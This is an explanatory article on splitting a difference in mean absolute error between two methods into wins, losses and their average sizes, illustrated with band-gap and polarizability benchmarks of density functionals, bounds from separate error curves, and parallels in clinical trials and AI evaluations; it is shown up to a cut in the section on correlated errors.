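# Comparing two methods on the same test items: splitting a difference in mean absolute error into wins and losses

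## Errors, averages and shared test items

People commonly compare two prediction methods by running both on a benchmark, a set of test cases with known answers, and averaging how far each method's answers lie from the truth. Suppose method A has a smaller average error than method B. For someone with a new case, such as a crystal that nobody has measured yet, A may well be the better choice. But the averages don't show how likely A is to come closer on that case, or how much larger its error could be than B's if it doesn't. Estimating either requires the methods' errors on each test case, which the averages leave out.

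One way to recover this information comes from computational chemistry. The equations for electrons in molecules and solids are too hard to solve exactly for most systems of interest, so chemists calculate energies and other properties with approximations and test those against reference values. A density functional is a rule that takes the density of electrons across a molecule or solid and returns an energy. Nobody knows the exact rule, so chemists choose among many approximate ones, such as LDA, B3LYP and HSE06. In *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, Pernot and Savin (2018) described a "wide gap" between what benchmark studies report and what a user needs to know to make this choice. In a later paper under the same main title, Pernot and Savin (2020) called ranking by average error "unsatisfactory". They proposed to split the difference between two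 averages into the share of cases on which one method is closer to the reference value (the systematic improvement probability) and the average amounts it gains on those cases and loses on the others.

### Items, errors and averages

An *item* is one test case together with its reference answer, the value that counts as the truth. In chemistry the reference answer is either a measurement or the result of a more accurate, usually much more expensive, calculation. Subtracting it from a method's answer gives the *signed error*, which is negative when the method came out too low. Without its sign, the same number is the *absolute error*, the plain size of the miss. (Pernot and Savin subtract in this order in 2018 and in the opposite order in 2020, which changes nothing once the sign is gone.) The *mean absolute error*, or MAE, is the average of the absolute errors |e| over all N items:

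MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_N|) / N

Chemists often call it the mean unsigned error, or MUE, and some papers have "average absolute deviation" for the same thing.

The numbers for the five items below are invented band gaps, in electronvolts (eV). A band gap is the energy needed to free an electron in a solid so that it can carry a current.

| Item | Reference | A's answer | B's answer | A's signed error | B's signed error | A's absolute error | B's absolute error | Paired difference |
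|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Method A has an MAE of 0.30 eV and method B has an MAE of 0.44 eV. B is too low on every item, so its mean signed error is −0.44 eV, the same size as its MAE. A's errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so its mean signed error is −0.06 eV, which understates the size of its typical error.

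Signed errors are still useful because they show whether a method consistently errs in one direction. Savin and Pernot (2020), in *Acknowledging User Requirements for Accuracy in Computational Chemistry Benchmarks*, compared two functionals on 471 measured band gaps: LDA, which has a reputation for gaps that are too small, and HSE06, which takes more computation. The mean signed errors were −1.2 eV for LDA and −0.1 eV for HSE06, while the standard deviations were similar, at 1.1 and 0.8 eV. Much of LDA's error is therefore a constant shift, which someone who only wants to know how the gap changes from one material to the next could subtract.

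The last column of the table gives the *paired difference*, which is A's absolute error on an item minus B's. A wins the item when the difference is negative, because its error is smaller, and loses when the difference is positive. A difference of zero is a *tie*, as on item 3, where the two methods miss the true value by the same amount in opposite directions.

Ties are usually rare when methods return numbers with many decimals. There is an exception in one of the nine published data sets to which Pernot and Savin (2020) applied their statistics in the second part of *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*. That data set included two variants of a correction for the weak attraction between atoms that do not share a bond, and with several functionals the two variants tied on all 41 test reactions.

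The five paired differences in the table add up to −0.7, so their average is −0.14. This equals the difference between the two MAEs, 0.30 − 0.44. For any two methods tested on the same items, the difference between their MAEs is the average of the paired differences. A reader who knows only the two MAEs can therefore work out the average of the last column, but nothing else about it.

### Reading a cumulative curve

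Chemists often plot errors as an *empirical cumulative distribution function*, or ECDF, which shows more detail than a single average but less than the full table. The curve gives the share of observations at or below each value on the horizontal axis. Method A's absolute errors, in sorted order, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its curve stays at zero until 0.1, where it steps up to 20% because one of the five items has an error that small. At 0.2 it steps up to 60% because two items share that error. It then stays flat until 0.4, where it steps up to 80%, and it reaches 100% at 0.6.

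The curve can be read from either axis. Going up from a tolerable error of, say, 0.3 eV gives 60%, so A was within 0.3 eV on three items out of five. Going across from a share of, say, 80% gives 0.4 eV, the smallest tolerance that covers four items out of five. If one method's curve is higher than another's at a given error, that method has more of its items within that error.

Pernot and Savin applied the first reading to real data in 2018. They drew the curve for B3LYP, a widely used functional, on the energies per atom needed to separate molecules into their atoms. At 2 kcal/mol, the curve stood at about 85%. Allowing for the limited number of molecules in the test, they put the chance of an error within 2 kcal/mol at between 80% and 90%, so one or two of every ten new calculations would miss by more. This forecast assumes that the new molecules resemble those in the test set, which no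 statistic computed from the test set can check.

The user has to choose the threshold. Thermochemists often take 1 kcal/mol as "chemical accuracy", but Savin and Pernot regard such standards as a convenience, since applications differ in the accuracy they need. For band gaps, they supposed that an error of 0.5 eV was acceptable. About two thirds of the HSE06 results met that threshold, but only a quarter of the LDA results did.

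The same kind of curve works for paired differences, which can be negative. The differences in the table, sorted, are −0.6, −0.5, −0.1, 0 and +0.5. Just left of zero, the curve is at 60%, the share of items that A wins. It rises to 80% at zero because one of the five items is a tie.

### Values with their uncertainty

Benchmark tables in this field contain entries such as 0.50(2) eV. *Standard Uncertainty and Relative Standard Uncertainty*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the digits in brackets are the standard uncertainty in the last digits of the value. For example, 0.50(2) means 0.50 ± 0.02, 4.8(2) means 4.8 ± 0.2, and 1.09(10) means 1.09 ± 0.10. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the true value lies within this interval about 68% of the time.

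The figure 0.50(2) eV is the MAE of the functional mBJ, the lowest of the fifteen that Pernot and Savin compared on the 471 band gaps. The uncertainty reflects the choice of solids, since a different set would have produced a somewhat different average, while the calculations themselves return the same answer every time. Pernot and Savin estimated this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, redrawing the items many times with replacement, recomputing the average for each draw, and taking the spread of those averages. The custom is slightly different in AI testing, where Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends printing the standard error in brackets, but written out in full, as in 65.5% (0.7%).

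### What shared items add

Sorting each column of absolute errors in the table by size, without recording which error belongs to which item, changes neither the MAEs nor the ECDFs. A's ECDF is never below B's, even though A's absolute error on item 4 is half an electronvolt larger than B's. A reader who saw only the curves could easily conclude, wrongly, that A is at least as good as B on every item.

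The sorted lists don't even determine how many items A loses. If the errors are paired in order of size, A wins four items, ties one and loses none. Another pairing matches A's 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with B's 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and A's remaining 0.1 and 0.2 with B's 0.6 and 0.8. A then loses three of the five items by small amounts and wins two by large ones. The MAEs are 0.30 and 0.44 in both cases. Choosing between these pairings requires a record of which errors belong to the same item.

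Savin and Pernot make this point about their own band gap curves, which they say show "only an overall behavior, not that for a specific system". HSE06 has a much better curve than LDA. When they subtracted the absolute errors solid by solid, HSE06 was closer in about 80% of cases. This gives users a strong reason to prefer HSE06 but does not guarantee that it will be closer for a particular solid.

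Developers compare AI models in the same way, by putting the same questions to both and scoring each answer either by the size of its error or as right or wrong. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark items to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, 50 times each. In all nine of their comparisons, they found some items on which performance had reliably improved and others on which it had reliably worsened.

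Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines that model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's. B may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the second explanation would be ruled out, and the same ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that B is better. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions. As long as the two models tend to do badly on the same questions, subtracting their scores question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

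Comparing methods on the same test items improves precision and also shows how the difference is spread across items. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from a trade in which each system solves tasks that the other fails. An engineer would act differently in each case, but no one can tell from the two averages alone which case occurred.

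A shared item must also be the same task for both methods, not just have the same name. Jarmak describes planning an experiment in which two systems would work on the same programming tasks. A review of the design found that one arm altered the code repository before handing it over and the other did not. She treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed despite having the same labels. Subtracting one system's score from the other's would have mixed the difference between the systems with the difference between two versions of the task.

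Given both methods' errors on each item, there are three sensible ways to rank them: by average error, by the number of items on which each has the smaller error, and by the risk of a large error. These rankings can disagree. Pernot and Savin compared two functionals, B97-1 and CAM-B3LYP, on 222 molecules. Their average errors, 0.85(5) and 0.90(9) kcal/mol respectively, are too close for a test set of this size to separate. CAM-B3LYP is clearly ahead on wins, with the smaller error on 67% of the molecules. But it has the greater risk of a large error: 5% of its errors exceed 4.1 kcal/mol, compared with 2.7 kcal/mol for B97-1. Pernot and Savin recommended B97-1 for avoiding large errors, and noted that CAM-B3LYP would give smaller errors overall.

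## How a difference in mean absolute error splits into wins and losses

CAM-B3LYP had a smaller error than B97-1 on two thirds of the molecules, but its mean absolute error (MAE) was no lower because it won by smaller amounts than it lost by. The difference between two MAEs depends on how often each method is closer and by how much. Pernot and Savin gave the exact relation in the first part of their 2020 study.

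### Four quantities

The calculation starts from the paired difference on each item i:

dᵢ = |eᵢ(A)| − |eᵢ(B)|

Here eᵢ(A) and eᵢ(B) are the two methods' errors on that item, and a negative dᵢ is a win for A. Let W be the number of items that A wins, L the number that it loses, and N the number of all items, including ties. Then:

SIP = W / N

loss share = L / N

mean gain = (sum of dᵢ over the items A wins) / W

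mean loss = (sum of dᵢ over the items A loses) / L

The systematic improvement probability (SIP) is the share of items that A wins, and the loss share is the share it loses. The mean gain is the average paired difference over the wins and is always negative. The mean loss is the average paired difference over the losses and is always positive.

A's improvement over B is systematic if A has the smaller error on every item, which gives an SIP of 1. Lower values show how far A falls short of that. The SIP can be read as a probability for new items only if they resemble the ones in the test.

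All four quantities describe a switch from B to A. For a switch from A to B, the SIP and the loss share swap values, and the mean gain and the mean loss swap values and change sign. Readers can therefore work out the results for one direction from a table that reports the other.

### Deriving the split

The derivation starts from the earlier result that the difference between two MAEs is the average of the paired differences:

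MAE(A) − MAE(B) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

Each item is a win, a loss or a tie, so the sum in brackets has three parts. The ties add nothing, because each of them has a paired difference of zero. The wins add up to W × mean gain, since an average multiplied by the number of things averaged gives back their total. In the same way, the losses add up to L × mean loss. This gives:

MAE(A) − MAE(B) = (W × mean gain + L × mean loss) / N

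W / N is the SIP and L / N is the loss share, so:

**MAE(A) − MAE(B) = SIP × mean gain + loss share × mean loss**

The first term is negative or zero, and the second is positive or zero. A has the lower MAE when the first term is larger in absolute value. If A wins no items, the mean gain is undefined, but the SIP is zero and the first term drops out. Likewise, the second term drops out if A loses no items.

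This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any two lists of errors on the same items, regardless of the number of items or the shape of the error distributions.

Ties still affect the result because they count towards N. Each tie lowers the win and loss shares a little and pulls the MAE difference towards zero. Pernot and Savin warn that switching to the method with the better average can worsen a result with a probability "close to" 1 − SIP. This probability is the loss share, which equals 1 − SIP only when there are no ties and is smaller otherwise.

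### A lower average with fewer wins

The following invented errors show how far the count of wins and the average can diverge.

| Item | A's absolute error | B's absolute error | Paired difference | Outcome for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | loss |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | loss |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | loss |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | tie |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | −4 | win |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | |

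A has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 2.0, but it is further from the truth on three of the five items and closer on only one. Its SIP is 0.2 and its loss share is 0.6. The mean gain is −4, from the single win, and the mean loss is 0.5. The formula gives:

0.2 × (−4) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5

This matches the difference between the two averages. As Pernot and Savin put it, "a few large improvements might overwhelm many small degradations".

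A's lead depends entirely on item 5. If B's error there were 3.5 instead of 6, the two MAEs would be equal, and if it were 3, B would have the lower MAE. Each method would have the same number of wins in all three cases, because B's error on item 5 would still be larger than A's.

The split works only if ties, such as item 4, are left out of both shares. 1 − SIP is 80% because it includes the tie, but A is worse on only 60% of the items. Crediting half of the tie to each method would make the shares 0.3 and 0.7. With the mean gain and mean loss unchanged, the formula would then give −0.85 instead of −0.5.

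### Other ways to score an item

The derivation needs only a score for each item and an average of those scores, so the same split works for any penalty averaged over items, not just absolute error. The penalty can even depend on the direction of the error. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, and allowed a larger penalty for an error in one direction than for an equal error in the other.

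Squaring the errors, a common choice, makes large errors count for more. In the five-item example, A's mean squared error is 2.35 and B's is 8. The SIP is still 0.2 and the loss share is still 0.6, because the larger of two absolute errors also has the larger square. But the mean gain is now −32 and the mean loss is 1.25, so the difference in mean squared error is 0.2 × (−32) + 0.6 × 1.25 = −5.65, which equals 2.35 − 8. The one large win now outweighs the three losses by more than eight to one, compared with less than three to one when the errors weren't squared.

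Penalizing errors more in one direction than the other can change which method wins. Suppose that overestimating a band gap is penalized twice as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. If one method's prediction is 0.4 eV too high and the other's is 0.4 eV too low, they tie on absolute error, but the method that overestimated loses under this penalty.

The split does not apply to some familiar statistics because they are not averages over items. The root mean squared error is the square root of an average, and Q95 is the absolute error that only 5% of items exceed. The difference in Q95 between two methods is not a sum of contributions from single items.

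The simplest case is a test that marks each answer right or wrong. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that reuse their benchmarks when they try to improve themselves. It scores each item +1 if only the new version of the agent passes, −1 if only the old version passes, and 0 otherwise. The average improvement is then the share of wins minus the share of losses. Every win and loss has the same size, so the version with more wins always has the better average.

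### How many wins a lower average requires

When wins and losses differ in size, winning more than half of the items is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lower MAE. The share of wins that is needed follows from the formula. Suppose there are no ties, so that the loss share is 1 − SIP. A has the lower MAE if its wins outweigh its losses:

SIP × |mean gain| > (1 − SIP) × mean loss

Moving the terms with the SIP to the left gives:

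SIP × (|mean gain| + mean loss) > mean loss

and therefore:

**SIP > mean loss / (|mean gain| + mean loss)**

The right-hand side is the break-even share, which depends only on the ratio of A's average win to its average loss. If A's wins and losses are equally large on average, A needs to win more than half of the items. If its wins are twice as large as its losses on average, it needs to win more than a third, and if they are half as large, more than two thirds.

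When some items are tied, the same rule applies to the rest. In the five-item example, A wins one of the four untied items, or 25%. The break-even share is 0.5 / (4 + 0.5), or about 11%. A's share is higher, so A has the lower MAE.

The rule explains the result for CAM-B3LYP. In the second part of Pernot and Savin's study, its error was on average 0.59 kcal/mol smaller than that of B97-1 when it was the more accurate of the two, and 1.3 kcal/mol larger when it was the less accurate. These differences give a break-even share of about 69%. CAM-B3LYP won 67% of the comparisons, with an uncertainty of three percentage points, so the test set cannot show whether it is above or below break-even. This is consistent with the two MAEs, which are also too close to separate.

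The opposite happened with two methods for band gaps, mBJ and HLE16. mBJ was closer on only 49% of the solids, but its MAE was lower, at 0.50 eV against 0.60 eV. Its mean gain was −0.44 eV and its mean loss was 0.23 eV, so winning more than about 34% of the solids was enough to give it the lower MAE.

The two MAEs already show which method has the lower average error, and the break-even share adds the margin. A method whose SIP is far above its break-even share would keep the lower MAE even if it won noticeably fewer items, provided that the mean sizes of its wins and losses stayed the same. The break-even share is not a forecast, since a single new item with a very large error can change the mean loss and therefore the break-even share itself.

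### Reading the split from a curve

The ECDF of the paired differences shows all of these quantities in one graph. In symbols, its height at a value x is:

F(x) = (number of items with dᵢ ≤ x) / N

Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020) write the curve for absolute errors the same way in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*.

For the five items above, the curve stays at 0% until −4, where the one win raises it to 20%. It stays at 20% until zero, where the tie raises it to 40%. The three losses then raise it to 100% at +0.5.

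The SIP is the height of the curve just left of zero, which is 20% here. The loss share is the distance from the curve at zero up to 100%, which is 60%.

The sizes of the wins and losses appear as areas:

- The area under the curve to the left of zero is SIP × |mean gain|. In the example it is a rectangle 4 wide and 0.2 high, with an area of 0.8.
- The area above the curve and below the 100% line, to the right of zero, is loss share × mean loss. In the example it is a rectangle 0.5 wide and 0.6 high, with an area of 0.3.

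Subtracting the first area from the second gives −0.5, the difference between the MAEs.

This always works because each area is a sum of contributions from single items. If A wins an item by 4, that item raises the curve by 1/N everywhere from −4 onwards. To the left of zero, it adds a strip 4 wide and 1/N high, with an area of 4/N. The strips for all the wins add up to the total size of the wins divided by N, which is SIP × |mean gain|. An item that A loses by 0.5 does not raise the curve until +0.5, so it leaves a gap of height 1/N below the 100% line between zero and +0.5. The gaps for all the losses add up to loss share × mean loss. A tie makes the curve jump at zero, which adds no area because the jump has no width.

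The same result holds for smooth curves, where there are no separate items to stack. *Integrated quantile functions* (Gushchin and Borzykh, 2017) proves it for any quantity with a finite average. The area under the quantity's cumulative curve to the left of zero is the average of the absolute value of its negative part, and the area above the curve to the right of zero is the average of its positive part.

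A reader can compare the two areas by eye. If the left one is larger, A has the lower MAE. A low, wide area on the left means A has a few large wins, while a tall, narrow one means it has many small wins. The two ends of the curve show the largest win and the largest loss, which the formula does not give.

### mBJ against LDA on 471 band gaps

Pernot and Savin illustrated the curve with two methods for calculating band gaps, LDA and mBJ. LDA treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. The newer mBJ, short for modified Becke–Johnson, is much more accurate for band gaps. But Mohn, Fjellvåg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Density Functional Theory for Accurate Calculation of Nitride Band Gaps* that mBJ is unsuitable for calculating total energies or optimising a crystal's structure. In their tests, it also took 22 times as much computing time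 as LDA.

On the 471 solids, mBJ had an MAE of 0.50 eV and LDA had one of 1.17 eV. The curve of paired differences, with mBJ as method A, gives these values:

| Quantity | mBJ against LDA |
|---|---|
| SIP | 0.85 |
| Loss share | 0.15 |
| Mean gain | −0.86 eV |
| Mean loss | 0.37 eV |

Putting them into the formula gives:

0.85 × (−0.86) + 0.15 × 0.37 = −0.731 + 0.056 = −0.675 eV

The difference between the two MAEs is 0.50 − 1.17 = −0.67 eV, so the two results agree within rounding. On the graph, the area to the left of zero is about thirteen times as large as the area to the right. With wins and losses of these sizes, mBJ needed to win just over 30% of the solids to have the lower MAE, and it won 85%.

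These figures come from the first part of the study. The table in the second part gives slightly different values for the same pair: an SIP of 0.84, a mean gain of −0.87 eV and a mean loss of 0.41 eV. Each differs from the earlier figure by no more than its standard uncertainty in that table, and together they also give a difference of about −0.67 eV.

Pernot and Savin describe switching from LDA to mBJ as accepting a risk. If the 471 solids are representative of the ones a user will study, there is a 15% chance that mBJ will give a worse gap than LDA, with an error that is larger by 0.37 eV on average and by as much as 1 eV in the worst cases. There is an 85% chance that the error will be smaller, by 0.86 eV on average. For most purposes the switch is worthwhile. The statement "mBJ is better by 0.67 eV" is true of the average but may not be true of any particular solid.

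The mean gain of 0.86 eV is the average improvement over only the solids where mBJ wins, so it overstates what a user should expect from switching to mBJ without knowing whether it will win. The expected improvement is the MAE difference, 0.67 eV.

The published graph also has shaded bands for the statistical uncertainty of each quantity and a vertical bar for the uncertainty of the measured gaps.

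### The same two methods on nitrides

A different set of solids can give a different split for the same two methods. Mohn and colleagues tested LDA and mBJ on 36 nitrides, compounds of nitrogen with other elements, because earlier benchmarks contained few of them. The MAEs were 0.30 eV for mBJ and 1.22 eV for LDA. The paper lists every calculated and measured gap, so readers can compute the paired differences.

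mBJ is closer on 34 of the 36 nitrides, which gives an SIP of 94%. The other two are ties. They are titanium nitride and vanadium nitride, which are metals and have no gap, and both methods correctly give zero. mBJ loses no items at all, so there is no mean loss. The mean gain is −0.97 eV, and the formula has only one term:

(34 / 36) × (−0.97) = −0.92 eV

This is the difference between the two published MAEs. Interpreting 1 − SIP as the risk of a worse result would give 6% here, but mBJ was never worse.

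Based on the larger benchmark alone, we would have expected mBJ to do worse than LDA on about five of the 36 nitrides. The 15% risk therefore depends on which solids are tested as much as on the two methods. The nitrides don't prove that the risk is zero for this class of material, because the sample is small and several are different crystal forms of the same compound.

The wins also vary widely in size. For hexagonal boron nitride, mBJ's error is smaller than LDA's by 1.73 eV. For beryllium nitride it is smaller by 0.01 eV, because LDA's gap is too small by 0.74 eV and mBJ's is too large by 0.73 eV. For calcium nitride and copper nitride, mBJ is ahead by 0.03 eV, and its error on copper nitride is still 1.13 eV. The SIP counts all four as wins, but a chemist studying any of the last three compounds would gain almost nothing by switching from LDA to mBJ.

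## Why error distributions that look alike can hide item-by-item differences

Error curves leave out which items the errors fall on, so two methods can have identical curves and still differ on every item.

### Ten items with the same ten errors

Suppose method A's absolute errors on ten items run from 1 to 10 in order. Method B's absolute errors run from 2 to 10 on the first nine items, and its error on the last item is 1.

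| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's absolute error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| B's absolute error | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Paired difference | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +9 |

Each method has exactly one error of each size from 1 to 10, so their curves coincide and both MAEs are 5.5. Any other statistic computed from one method's errors alone, such as the median or Q95, is also the same for both. But A's error is smaller than B's by 1 on nine items and larger by 9 on the tenth. The SIP is therefore 0.9, and the split gives an MAE difference of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.

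The *marginal* distribution of a method's errors describes that method alone, while the *joint* distribution records both methods' errors on each item as a pair. The joint distribution determines both marginal distributions, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, if each method has ten different errors on ten items, the errors can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways without changing either marginal distribution.

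No pairing of these errors gives A more than nine wins. A cannot win the item where B has its smallest error, because A's smallest error is the same size. So if two methods have identical distributions of N distinct errors, A can win at most N − 1 items. Shifting B's errors by one place, as in the table, reaches this limit for any N. With 471 solids, A could win 470 and still have the same curve as B. It could also win none, if the two methods had the same error on every solid.

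### When one curve is above the other

If A's curve is never below B's and is above it in places, A has at least as many items as B within any tolerance, and more within some. Statisticians call this *stochastic dominance*. It ensures that A has a lower MAE and a lower average under any other penalty that increases with the size of the error.

Method A can have a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than method B and still be worse on most items. For example, A's errors on ten items might be 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and B's might be 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 10.5. If both lists are in the same item order, A wins all ten items by 0.5. But B's error could instead be 1.5 on the item where A's is 2, 2.5 on the item where A's is 3, and so on, with B's error of 10.5 on the item where A's is 1. A then loses nine items by 0.5 and wins one by 9.5. In both cases, the MAE is 5.5 for A and 6.0 for B.

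Pernot and Savin warn that the error curves for mBJ and LDA could leave the "false impression" that mBJ is consistently better.

### What two separate curves can establish

The two error distributions place some limits on the number of wins. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) traces the mathematics to Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked for the best possible bounds on the distribution of a sum of two quantities when only their separate distributions are known. Makarov and Rüschendorf answered the question independently in 1982, and Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer gave another proof in 1987. Bounds on a difference follow from reversing the sign of one quantity.

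For the win share, the lower bound takes only a few steps. Choose any error size t, and write F_A(t) and F_B(t) for the heights of the two curves there. Suppose that A's error is at most t on 70% of the items and B's is at most t on 30%. Even if those 30% all lie within A's 70%, there remain 40% of the items on which A's error is at most t and B's is larger. A wins every one of them. In general:

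**SIP ≥ F_A(t) − F_B(t)**

This is true for every t, so the best lower bound is the largest vertical distance by which A's curve is above B's.

The upper bound comes from counting items that A cannot win, which include every item where B's error is at most t and A's is at least t:

**SIP ≤ 1 − (F_B(t) − share of A's errors below t)**

The last term leaves out errors exactly equal to t, which matters because the curve for any finite list of errors rises in jumps. In the ten-item example, F_B(t) exceeds the share of A's errors below t by 0.1 at every whole number t from 1 to 10, so the SIP is at most 0.9, as before. Zhang and Richardson found that earlier published bounds on a difference did not account for such jumps correctly. Those bounds were valid, but the lower one was sometimes looser than necessary.

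One of their numerical examples has three possible outcomes, which can be read as errors of 0, 1 and 2 on ten items:

| Absolute error | Items for A | Items for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |

A's curve is above B's until both reach 100%. The largest gap is 40 percentage points, at an error of 0, so A wins at least four items. A cannot win the three items that B gets exactly right, so it wins at most seven.

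With the same MAEs, 0.5 for A and 1.2 for B, A could lose no items or as many as three. If B's three exact answers fall on items that A also gets exactly right, and A's three errors fall on items where B has errors of the same size, A wins four items, ties six and loses none. If B's exact answers instead fall on the three items where A is wrong, A wins seven and loses three.

The true share can be far from the bound. About two thirds of HSE06 band gaps and a quarter of LDA band gaps are within 0.5 eV, which guarantees only that HSE06 is closer on at least about 40% of the solids. Savin and Pernot found that it was closer on about 80%. Kim (2014), in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions*, notes that bounds of this kind are often too wide to be informative in practice. They are least useful when the two curves nearly coincide, since the lower bound is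 then close to zero and the upper bound close to one.

Bounds also exist for the rest of the curve of paired differences, such as the share of items that A wins by at least 1. But a pairing that reaches the bound at one point generally does not reach it at another, so some curves within the bounds could not come from any pairing. Firpo and Ridder (2007), in *Bounding the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, obtained more informative bounds by also using the average difference, which is known from the two separate averages.

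### Patients and test items

Much of this work comes from medicine and economics, where researchers often must use bounds. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes Makarov's bounds as "a central tool" for studying how a treatment's effect varies between individuals. In a typical trial, each patient receives one of two treatments, and nobody observes the same patient's outcome under the other. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so researchers can estimate the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. Recruiting more patients makes these estimates more precise but does not reveal the joint distribution of outcomes under both treatments.

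The chance that a treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated patient is generally not the chance that a patient benefits from treatment, as Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022) stress in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*. The two can differ widely. In the ten-item example, A's error is smaller than B's on 90% of the items, but if we draw one of A's errors and, independently, one of B's, A's is smaller only 45% of the time.

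In *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025) reanalysed a trial of 577 women whose placenta had not come out within 30 minutes of giving birth. Doctors injected either oxytocin or salt water into the umbilical vein and recorded who then needed the placenta removed by hand. The risk of needing removal by hand was almost the same in both groups (risk ratio 0.98), and the original study concluded that oxytocin had no effect.

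When the outcome is either success or failure, the share of patients who succeed only with the treatment is at least the success rate with the treatment minus the success rate without it, or zero if that difference is negative. It is at most the success rate with the treatment or the failure rate without it, whichever is lower. For oxytocin, these limits were 0% and 38%. The trial is consistent with oxytocin helping nobody, but also with it helping more than a third of the women and harming almost as many.

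Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. Fan and Park (2009), in *Partial Identification of the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Its Confidence Sets*, studied the case where a measure of that dependence is known. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues had no such measure, so they assumed that among women with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome under one treatment would change the chance of success under the other by at most 20 percentage points. Their estimates of the share who benefit then ranged from 10% to 35%, but the trial cannot test the assumption.

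The same thing happens with more than two outcomes. In an invented example from *Counterfactual harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026), patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not become active, receive either strong antibiotics or no treatment. Outcomes are scored from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects. The average score is 3.5 in both groups, yet between half and two thirds of the patients do better with the antibiotics than they would without them.

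Benchmarks rarely have this problem. A chemist can run two functionals on the same molecule without the first run affecting the second, so both errors are available for every item and the SIP is a simple count. But readers can make that count only if someone publishes the individual results. If they have only averages or curves, they are in much the same position as the medical researchers. When Pernot and Savin collected their nine data sets, they found that many benchmark studies had "practically inaccessible data", and they had to extract some results by hand from tables in PDF files.

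### Four overlapping curves

One of the nine data sets shows how much nearly identical curves can hide. It covers 135 molecules and their polarizability, which is how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. Thakkar and Wu compiled the data set and compared the predictions of seven methods with measured values. They expressed each error as a percentage of the measured value because errors tend to be larger for molecules with larger polarizabilities.

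Four of the methods have error curves that overlap over the whole range. Three are density functionals, called LC-τHCTH, M11 and M06-2X. The fourth, MP2, is a different kind of approximation that does not use a density functional. Their MAEs are between 3.0% and 3.2%, each with an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, and their Q95 values, at 10% or 11%, do not separate them either. LC-τHCTH has the lowest MAE, 3.0(3)%. Pernot and Savin compared it with the other three molecule by molecule, with these results:

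| LC-τHCTH against | SIP | Mean gain (percentage points) | Mean loss (percentage points) | MAE of the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M11 | 0.47(4) | −1.4(1) | 1.16(10) | 3.1(3)% |
| M06-2X | 0.53(4) | −1.2(1) | 1.0(1) | 3.2(3)% |
| MP2 | 0.45(4) | −1.3(3) | 0.8(1) | 3.2(3)% |

LC-τHCTH is closer than M11 on about 63 molecules, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Assuming there are no ties, M11 is closer on the other 72 or so, by 1.16 points on average. The mean difference is therefore 0.47 × (−1.4) + 0.53 × 1.16 = −0.04 points, which agrees with the difference between the published MAEs within rounding.

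The average paired difference, ignoring sign, is 0.47 × 1.4 + 0.53 × 1.16, or about 1.3 percentage points. This is more than ten times the 0.1-point difference between the published MAEs, and about 40% of a typical error. The choice of method therefore often matters for a single molecule, even though the error curves look alike and the choice makes almost no difference over many molecules. If each method wins mainly on particular kinds of molecule, a chemist could do better than either method alone by choosing according to the kind, but the curves don't show whether such a pattern exists.

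### Correlation between the two sets of errors

How far the paired differences spread depends on whether the two methods tend to have their large errors on the same items. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 if the two sets of errors rise and fall together exactly, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. For absolute errors with the same standard deviation s:

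standard deviation of the paired differences = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

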